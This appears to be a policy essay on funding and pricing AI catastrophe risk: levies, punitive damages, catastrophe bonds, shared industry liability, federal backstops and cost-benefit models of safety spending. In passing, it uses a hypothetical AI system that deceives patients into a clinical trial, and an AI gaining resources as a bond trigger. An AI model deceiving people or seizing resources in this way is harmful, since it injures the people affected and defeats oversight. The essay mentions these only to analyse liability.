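Suppose the survey asks for the annual probability of a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Respondents predict that 15% of the group will answer "above 1%", but 30% do, so that answer scores ln(30/15), or 0.69. They predict that 65% will answer "below 0.1%", but only 50% do, so that answer scores ln(50/65), or −0.26. Honest answers can score well because someone who has seen evidence of danger has reason to think that others have seen it too, and so expects their own view to be more common than the group predicts.

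The method has demanding requirements:

- Most respondents must be honest and must expect the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to outnumber developers heavily.
- Predictions must come from private knowledge. He would bar participants from running their own surveys of experts shortly beforehand.
- Respondents must not collude. He proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.
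- A developer must not gain by understating the risk. The government could pay enough for honest answers to outweigh the saving, or ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee.

Paying respondents enough to answer honestly could be expensive. If one of 100 respondents believes the probability is 1% but reports zero, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points, which lowers the estimated expected harm from a trillion-dollar disaster by $100 million. It is cheaper to ignore each developer's own answer when setting its levy. A developer would then save nothing directly by understating the risk, though developers could still gain by agreeing to understate it together.

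Disagreement about the tail is a harder problem because the method rewards experts for answering honestly but doesn't reconcile their answers. Suppose three honest experts each believe a different one of the tail indices in the running example, with a $100 trillion ceiling. The total fee is $22 billion a year if it is based on the average of their expected losses, and $1.25 billion if it is based on the median. When payouts are limited to $20 billion, the average is only 21% above the median.

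Prelec's proof also assumes that respondents share the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Forecasters of AI risk may not satisfy that assumption, since months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely narrowed the gap between specialists and superforecasters. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing, though the available studies are consistent with the theory.

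Trout would spend the revenue on public programmes, including safety research, so the scheme wouldn't build up a balance for victims. Developers would choose research projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, whereas a single contribution of $4 million attracts no government money. The formula favours research that several developers expect to use, which is sensible for safety work that each of them could otherwise leave to someone else.

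### Punitive damages for harm that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to impose the charge after smaller accidents. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains that nobody can collect damages after extinction, or after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that courts can compensate but that could have been far worse.

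The punitive damages awarded to a particular plaintiff would be

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uncompensable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uncompensable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

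In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives patients into taking part. If deploying it created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, N would be one millionth of the value of humanity's survival. Under the two ceilings based on present lives, N would be $12 billion or $80 billion.

Punitive awards can be as hard to collect as the damages they replace. Suppose the system had a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm to patients, so that CT is $10 million. If the harm occurs and EP equals EA, punitive damages at the lower value of N are $12 billion × 100/10 = $120 billion. Because the developer had a 90% chance of paying nothing, its expected payment is the intended $12 billion. But Weil says that liability policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion, and few companies could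 pay the rest. He also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would reduce the award to $12 billion and the developer's expected payment to $1.2 billion, a tenth of the risk it created.

N also depends on where compensation stops being practical. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper but would start lower in practice and raise it for companies that can show they have more cover. With a $100 trillion ceiling, moving the threshold from $10 billion to $1 trillion reduces the expected harm above it by about 91% at α = 1.5 but only 9% at α = 0.5. When the tail is very fat, even a large increase in insurance would leave most of the expected harm uncovered.

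Weil argues that incentives will be about right even if juries' estimates are noisy, as long as they are correct on average. But a jury that hears experts defend $0.30 billion, $1.25 billion and $63 billion may settle on the middle figure. If juries do this consistently, their errors won't cancel out and they will undercharge.

Trout's 2024 paper makes four other objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's due process guarantee. Harms that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would be inconsistent and miss much of the available information. And developers might find that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. Weil acknowledges the legal obstacle. US courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and limit their ratio to compensatory damages.

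He also concedes that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he relies on the elasticity terms to prevent this, because they concentrate the damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. But he accepts in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI that the scheme can't charge developers for a risk that produces no small accidents. A fund levy or an indemnity fee avoids this problem because developers pay it before any accident happens.

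### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that a company that risks everyone's life should pay everyone in advance for taking that risk. An ordinary insurance policy against human extinction would be almost free, since the insurer would never have to pay a claim. He presents advance payment as a point of principle rather than a policy that governments could carry out, and advocates an internationally enforced halt to AI development instead.

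One reader calculated that AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, using the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by 2100 and valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output. The result depends heavily on both inputs. With the annual probabilities implied by the same forecasting tournament and the two ceilings based on present lives, companies would owe between about $600 billion a year and $31 trillion a year, the latter being roughly a quarter of world output.

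Several readers objected to the principle. One said that a payment in advance isn't insurance. This is a fair objection to the name, but a corrective levy has to be collected before the harm if nobody will be left to collect it afterwards. The same reader pointed out that the payment depends on a probability with no objective value, because there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate it. Another worried that lawmakers could use their discretion over such estimates to punish activities they disliked. Both concerns apply to any corrective levy for extinction, and a survey like Trout's would only partly answer them.

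Another objection is that some people would not accept the risk at any price. One reader would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if he already had $50 million. One such person could block a scheme that required everyone's consent. This objection is strong when the risk is high but weak when it is tiny, since people routinely accept small risks of death for money.

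Soares suggested that companies might pay partly with a share of the wealth that AI creates. A reader replied that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest could offer to keep 9% instead, without changing anything today. A cash levy avoids this loophole. The reader also noted that a large enough charge could block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Because a corrective levy is based only on harms, it works properly only if developers can capture enough of the benefits to pay it.

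### What to charge for

Differences in tail risk matter less for dividing a financing levy among developers than for dividing a corrective one. Two developers might have equal revenue, and so pay the same under a revenue levy, and have equal chances of causing an event above $1 billion, but have tail indices of 1.5 and 0.5. With a fund limit of $20 billion, expected payouts for the developer with the 0.5 index would be three times the other's. Its expected harm to society, capped at $100 trillion, would be about 200 times as large.

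Usage is a better base for the financing levy than revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider a crude measure of exposure. They would rather track the number of requests to a model or the amount of text it processes, and would give discounts for good safeguards. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. Differences of that size are reasonable for expected payouts under a limit, but they are far smaller than a 200-fold difference in expected harm.

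Trout's indemnity fee is based on training compute because compute is easy to measure and may track capability. In the AXRP interview, Weil objects that two systems of the same size can carry very different risks, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. He would prefer to tax misalignment. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk, his current framework includes insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

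Trout's 2025 article partly defends crude bases. Even if insurers can't tell which developer is more careful, charging by the scale of operations can discourage developers from deploying too much too quickly, though it won't reward them for deploying more carefully.

A levy based on assessed risk would reward care, but it requires someone to assess the risk. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that the public had no independent way to tell developers with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. Insurers also can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If developers choose and pay their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out.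 The fund should therefore choose the assessors itself and pay them out of the levy.

Until such assessments are reliable, a designer could set a usage-based levy to cover expected payouts and add a separate surcharge for the most capable models. The surcharge would openly reflect a judgement about tail risk, and lawmakers could change it without affecting the levy that covers expected payouts.

### Revising the rate

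Kousky (2018) explains that the capital behind catastrophe insurance can make premiums seem too high in good years. Developers will probably press for a lower levy after a quiet decade. If events occurred once every ten years on average, 37% of decades would have none.

A decade without events justifies a lower estimate of the event rate if the risk has stayed constant. A designer who started with three events in thirty years now has three in forty, so the expected payout falls by a quarter. But if AI use doubles every year, the eleventh year will see about as much use as the ten quiet years combined. If the risk per unit of use is constant, the quiet decade is still consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of three events in the eleventh year. The designer should therefore base revisions on the number of events per unit of use.

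In the example, events above $1 billion occur once every ten years on average whatever the value of α, so a decade without one provides no evidence about α. The size of an event does provide evidence, and a large event is far more informative than a small one. The table shows the credence in α = 1.5, 1 and 0.5 after a single event, calculated by Bayes' rule from equal starting credences.

| Evidence | Credence in α = 0.5 | Expected payout, $20 billion limit | Expected harm, $100 trillion ceiling |
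|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | $0.48 billion a year | $22 billion a year |
| One event of $2 billion | 26% | $0.45 billion a year | $17 billion a year |
| One event of $100 billion | 81% | $0.72 billion a year | $52 billion a year |

After the $100 billion event, the financing levy would rise by about half, not counting any increase to refill the fund, and the corrective levy would more than double.

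Near misses can supply evidence about the tail before a catastrophe occurs. One approach is to count each near miss as a fraction of an event, equal to the estimated chance that it would have become a very large loss. Suppose four near misses in ten years each had a 5% chance of costing more than $100 billion. They count as 0.2 events in ten years, or one every 50 years. That is twice the frequency in the example at α = 0.5 and 20 times the frequency at α = 1. Assessors could easily be wrong about the 5%, so the fund should publish a range and have more than one group make the estimates.

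The fund should use hindsight when it sets the levy, even though a court should not when it sets Weil's damages. Weil fixes N at what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it deployed the system, because the court is judging the decision to deploy. The levy covers future risk, so the fund should use everything it has learned since.

Developers will hide near misses if reporting one raises their own levy. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. If a reported near miss leads to a higher levy, the fund could spread the increase across the whole industry, and it could charge extra to a developer that concealed a near miss.

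## Paying for losses above the fund's limit

A levy can fill a $20 billion fund, but some events will cause larger losses. In the running example, about one event in 90 exceeds $20 billion at α = 1.5, one in 20 at α = 1 and more than one in five at α = 0.5. If no one has a legal duty to pay the excess, victims bear it until a government decides to help them.

### Cutting a loss into layers

Insurers share very large losses by dividing them into layers. Whoever takes the layer from a to b pays nothing until the loss X passes a, then every dollar up to b, and nothing more:

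payment = min(X, b) − min(X, a).

Suppose developers and their insurers cover the first $1 billion of losses from any event, and the fund covers losses between $1 billion and $20 billion. If an event costs $50 billion, developers and their insurers pay $1 billion, the fund pays $19 billion, and $30 billion is left for others.

The expected payment is the difference between two values of the capped-loss formula used to set the levy. The table shows how the expected loss divides among five layers in the running example, with a ceiling of $100 trillion.

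| Layer | Who might hold it | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | Developers and their insurers | 33% | 8% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion to $20 billion | Catastrophe fund | 52% | 24% | 1.1% |
| $20 billion to $100 billion | Other developers, capital markets | 8% | 13% | 1.8% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | Government | 5% | 18% | 6.8% |
| $1 trillion to $100 trillion | Probably nobody | 2% | 37% | 90% |

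At α = 1, every layer whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit has the same expected loss. At α = 0.5, each such layer has about three times the expected loss of the one below it, so the top layer accounts for most of the expected loss even though only 3% of events reach it.

The fund is still useful at α = 0.5. Together, the fund and the insurers would cover all losses in 78% of events, but those events account for very little of the expected loss.

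### Insurers and a developers' mutual

Private insurers currently sell little cover for AI. According to Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A first layer of about $500 million is therefore more realistic today than one of $1 billion.

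Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The frontier developers who own it would have their own money at stake, so they would enforce safety standards on one another, review one another's incidents and pay jointly for safety research. The proposal responds to a weakness of the courts, where most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers and no expert investigates what went wrong.

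This kind of mutual supervision has good precedents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite two in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also a mutual, helps US nuclear operators police themselves. They also think an AI mutual could overcome the free-rider problem in safety research, where every developer benefits from research that any one of them pays for.

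The mutual is weaker as a source of money. A fire mutual has many members, and its losses can't exceed the value of their houses. An AI mutual would have perhaps five members with similar products, and one member could cause losses far greater than all five are worth. If α is below 1, adding members doesn't reduce the reserve needed per member. Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but don't expect them to supply most of the capital.

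A market crash could weaken insurers and the mutual at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI would therefore hurt even insurers with no AI customers, because their investments would lose value. The mutual and the fund should both keep their reserves in short-term government debt or other assets that would hold their value in such a crash.

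### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises the money before the event. Investors put cash into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the cash to pay for the losses, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get their cash back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil propose such bonds for AI in their commentary for AI Frontiers. They estimate that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want a further four to six times that amount for bearing the risk. Their coupon is therefore

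2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the cover. Past bonds have had multiples of roughly two to five, with higher ones for new or poorly modelled risks. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

At the same rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, two to three times the $1 billion levy in the running example. After ten years without a catastrophe, developers would have paid at least the full amount of the cover and have nothing left, whereas the levy would have put $10 billion in the fund. But bonds provide their full cover from the first day, so a designer could use them to protect a new fund and reduce them as its balance grows. At a 12% coupon, covering the shrinking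 gap below $20 billion for 20 years would cost about $24 billion, more than the fund itself.

The price depends heavily on the 2% estimate. For a bond that covers losses between $20 billion and $40 billion, the running example gives an expected loss of 1.9% a year at α = 0.5, 0.35% at α = 1 and 0.07% at α = 1.5. At α = 1, Reti and Weil's multiples would imply a coupon of 1.7% to 2.4%, or at most $490 million a year. Investors unsure of α would probably charge much more.

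Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger:

- A court award is accurate, but victims may wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount, allows fast payment. It is hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

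Under one proposed bond, a technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court ruling on liability would release it. Each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

The bond's cash is safe if the developer fails, because the separate entity already holds it. Selling the bonds would be difficult, however. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices and so on the rest of their portfolios. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably lower AI shares at the same time as it caused losses on the bonds. They suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but that would add to the cost. After a catastrophe, it could be impossible to replace the bonds at any reasonable price.

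Reti and Weil argue that a failed sale of catastrophe bonds would be informative, since it might mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful about what the market would reveal, because developers know much more than investors and somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Even in the cyber market, where insurers have far more experience than they do with AI, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

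### Making other developers share the bill

Bonds and funds require money before a catastrophe happens. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes making the rest of the industry pay when a developer causes a catastrophe that it can't pay for. The proposal is based on US state guaranty associations, which make solvent insurers cover the claims of failed ones. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

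Suppose each of five equally risky developers can pay $50 billion and one of them causes a $150 billion loss. It pays $50 billion and fails, and the other four owe $25 billion each. Victims recover all their losses, rather than the third they would recover under ordinary liability. The other four would also have had a strong reason to watch the fifth beforehand. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual of their own. He would add an antitrust exemption to the law so they could do this without legal risk.

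The scheme is weaker if the catastrophe also damages the survivors. If customers abandon AI and each survivor's ability to pay falls by 60%, to $20 billion, the four can pay only $80 billion. Victims are then $20 billion short and all five developers are bankrupt. A limit on what each survivor owes would keep the industry solvent but leave more of the loss to the government or the victims.

Spreading the bill across the industry could also make developers careless. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge other developers only after the responsible firm has run out of money. But he sees a case for rescuing a firm if its collapse would interrupt important safety work or put its technology in worse hands. The industry could then lend the firm the money.

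Shared liability also works only if a court first finds somebody liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the US administration favours liability over new safety rules, but it is still unsettled whether the developer or the user is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. A fund can avoid waiting for a court to decide if its law lets it pay victims first and pursue the responsible company later.

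### Charges collected after the event

Two US programmes already collect money from an industry after a catastrophe. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program charges insurers nothing in advance for federal protection. The protection applies once the Treasury has certified an attack and the year's insured terrorism losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business, and the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. The deductibles range from under $1 million to over $1 billion (Sartain 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*).

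The Treasury later recovers some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) describes the rules. The law sets an industry retention, which for 2025 was the smaller of $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. The Treasury must collect 140% of the difference between that retention and what insurers have paid without reimbursement. The table applies the 2025 rules to two hypothetical attacks, assuming that every affected insurer's losses exceed its deductible.

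| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of affected insurers (assumed) | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share of the rest | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Treasury's payment | $16 billion | $48 billion |
| Compulsory recovery from the industry | $22.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

After the smaller attack, the Treasury recovers more than it paid. After the larger one, insurers have already borne nearly the whole retention, so taxpayers bear most of the cost unless the Treasury imposes an optional surcharge to recover the rest. The surcharge can't exceed 3% of premiums. On the $314.1 billion of eligible premiums in 2024, the maximum surcharge would raise about $9.4 billion a year and take about five years to recover the remainder. The example helps explain why the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that changing the retention would affect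 the government's exposure more than changing the deductible or the insurers' share.

The programme is capped at $100 billion of insured losses a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains that neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for losses above the cap. If insured losses reached $200 billion, half would go unpaid.

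The Treasury has never certified an attack, so nobody knows how well recovery would work. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The Senate passed an extension on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). By then, both chambers had approved seven more years but still disagreed about key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

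It would also exclude most AI catastrophes, because they would be accidents rather than terrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about cyber losses and recommends a separate federal reinsurance programme for them.

Nuclear power has an arrangement closer to what an AI fund would need. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both layers, according to Trout and colleagues. Operators fund the industry's layer through retrospective premiums, which they owe only if an accident exceeds the first layer. With just over 90 reactors in the country, $13 billion comes to roughly $140 million per reactor.

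The same $13 billion divided among five AI developers would be $2.6 billion each. Nuclear operators can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's plant, but after another developer's accident, AI developers might lose their customers, or governments might order them to withdraw similar models, just when the charge is due.

A charge on AI customers would fall on more people, as the terrorism surcharge does. If AI revenue were $100 billion a year, a 3% surcharge would raise $3 billion a year and take almost seven years to collect $20 billion, or more than thirteen if revenue halved after the catastrophe. Victims can't wait that long, so the Treasury or another lender would have to advance the money. A designer who relies on later charges should arrange that credit beforehand and check whether the industry could repay it if revenue fell sharply.

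### A staged federal backstop

Allen recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI modelled on Price-Anderson, with federal money covering only losses beyond what the industry pays. In a sketch he credits to Trout and colleagues, private insurance covers roughly $500 million and an industry pool covers an amount in the low tens of billions. He thinks the amounts matter less than the order of payment, which leaves developers and insurers with their own money at risk.

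Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance, but uses the pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. That would help with routine claims, though federal reinsurance would have to pay sooner unless the pool had a separate reserve for large events.

Allen's plan proceeds in stages because nobody yet has the data to set its terms. He would first create an incident database and have state and federal officials identify which AI losses insurers exclude. An AI version of the terrorism data call could add cost estimates. Some insurance scholars expect private cover to develop without federal help. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. The government would then pay no claims, but its promise to pay can encourage risk-taking even in years when it pays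 nothing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme, which charges no advance premium, has encouraged risk-taking.

The law would need to define the trigger in advance. Allen wants it to specify the kind of model failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event. He cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, and the case settled only in January 2024.

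The next table applies such an arrangement to a $100 billion event. In the second column, the fund is only half full and the surviving developers can pay only half of what they owe.

| Payer | All layers pay in full | Fund and developers fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, first $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fund, up to $20 billion | $19.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Later charges on developers, next $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
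| Government or victims | $60 billion | $79.5 billion |

For a $1 trillion event, the last row would rise to $960 billion or $979.5 billion. The reliability of the lower layers matters a great deal for a $40 billion event but very little for a $1 trillion one.

Trout and colleagues argue that governments already insure such losses implicitly, because no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A government that promises help in advance can ask for premiums and safety measures in return. A clear promise might also stop insurers from withdrawing in panic, as they did from terrorism cover after September 2001. Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew and the economy slowed.

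A fair price for the promise is hard to set because the expected payout depends heavily on α. If the government covers losses from $40 billion to $1 trillion, its expected payout in the running example is about $25 million a year at α = 1.5, $320 million at α = 1 and $5.1 billion at α = 0.5. Taxpayers then bear the uncertainty that the fund avoids by limiting its payouts.

Government money has limits too, because a state can borrow after a catastrophe only if lenders expect it to collect taxes later. It could probably finance a $100 billion loss in one region, but it could not compensate people for a lasting collapse of the economy it taxes.

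### Whether to cap liability

A cap makes cover easier to sell, because an insurer can hold capital against a known maximum. Trout and colleagues credit the Price-Anderson system with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the nuclear market and take on more risk than they otherwise would have. Sartain argues that the terrorism programme's limits let insurers quantify their exposure and offer cover. Developers and their investors can also plan around a known maximum. Victims may be paid sooner if the law also makes one party responsible without proof of fault.

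The objection is that a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Suppose α is 0.5 and one developer creates all the risk in the running example. Suppose also that a precaution would halve the frequency of events above $1 trillion, from once in 316 years to once in 632, and change nothing else. If liability is capped at $20 billion, the precaution saves the developer an expected $32 million a year. It saves society an expected $30 billion or so a year if damage from one event can't exceed $100 trillion.

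Removing the cap would help less than this comparison suggests. A developer that can pay only $50 billion would save $79 million a year from the same precaution, because bankruptcy would still cap its losses. Even if five such developers shared unlimited liability and could each still pay $50 billion, together they would save about $395 million a year. Scholars disagree about whether the law should go further by expanding punitive damages, as Weil favors, or limit them to make insurance easier to buy.

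The cap does matter, though, for losses that developers could pay, because between $20 billion and $50 billion it shifts the cost from a solvent company to victims or taxpayers. A designer who needs a cap to attract insurers should therefore cap the insurer's policy before capping the developer's liability. If lawmakers also cap the developer's liability, they should set the cap near what the company could pay and raise it as the company grows. They would still need safety rules or a surcharge paid in advance to address losses above that amount.

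## How far to rely on cost-benefit analysis

Layers of cover give a developer no financial reason to prevent losses far above what it can pay. Part of a levy might therefore do more good if it were spent on preventing catastrophes. Governments often make such choices using cost-benefit analysis, which has been central to US rule-making since 1981, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) warns that the method requires analysts to estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, which they may be unable to do for runaway AI.

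### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The fullest cost-benefit treatment of AI catastrophe is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so Jones values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that amount is 5% to 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in response to COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

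That sum assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it may not. Society has income y and spends x of it on safety during a dangerous period, at the end of which humanity either dies out or survives. It chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the future to people alive today and β discounts that value. At the best x, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

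u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV.

Safety spending has diminishing returns. Once society has spent z years' worth of GDP in total, the risk is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^z.

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the danger is ten years away. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Relative risk aversion is 2, a life is worth 180 years of consumption, and future generations are given no weight.

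With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them, and the average was 8.1%. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford profile of Jones (Gilson 2026).

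### An error in the baseline

The baseline fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person.

The mismatch arises because Jones's equation compares the effect of ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending returns less than half its value, and optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. The table compares Jones's published results with those from the same equations after this correction.

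| Change from the baseline | Jones's result (GDP a year) | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger twenty years ahead | 10.2% | 0 |
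| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. In the model, spending is then justified only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the 15.8% result requires a risk of 10%. Over Jones's ranges, roughly five in six simulations would give zero spending. Jones's August 2025 slides use the same equations, and the abstract of his published chapter repeats the conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

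Large spending can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than Jones assumed. At a risk of 5% over the decade, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year. Five percent was the median answer in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, though that question had no ten-year limit.

Even the uncorrected model is very sensitive near its threshold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists gave a probability of extinction equivalent to 0.38% a decade, and the superforecasters gave one equivalent to 0.05%. The recommended spending under Jones's original equations is 5.4% of GDP a year at the specialists' figure and zero at the superforecasters'.

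### What the discussants questioned

Two economists who discussed the paper focused on its inputs. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in safety, but she doubts that the price people put on small individual risks shows what they would pay to prevent extinction. As a test, she roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion over a decade and halved an annual asteroid risk of about 2.4 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. At that lower value, Jones's baseline answer is zero even before the correction.

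Low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that $0.75 million is the right value. Chevalier suggests that the public may misjudge very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the expense to one another because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. She expects free-riding to be worse for AI, since a country that ignores safety can also profit from faster development. A national fund that pays for safety research would face the same problem.

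Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (slides dated 2023, apparently by mistake), questions the survey estimates of extinction risk. The possible biases he lists include framing, overconfidence and the tendency to overstate small probabilities. He also asks whether safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI. Finally, he notes that a price on deaths leaves out catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power.

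### Why Jones gets a finite answer

Jones treats extinction as a single outcome and estimates its price from the choices people are observed to make between wages and safety. His model excludes the near-zero consumption that makes Weitzman's price infinite, so its result is finite no matter how likely extinction is.

Jones's figure of 180 years of consumption plays the same role as Weitzman's λ, which was 1,000 in the 83% example. Jones's model excludes near-zero consumption by assumption, so a fund designer can't use it to work out how much to spend on avoiding a collapse that leaves survivors.

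### A narrower case for prevention

Shulman and Thornley put the same dollar value on a life but start from a list of measures, such as better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

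Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, 1.6 times the package's cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. The ratio exceeds 20 if the value of life is also higher and the discount rate lower.

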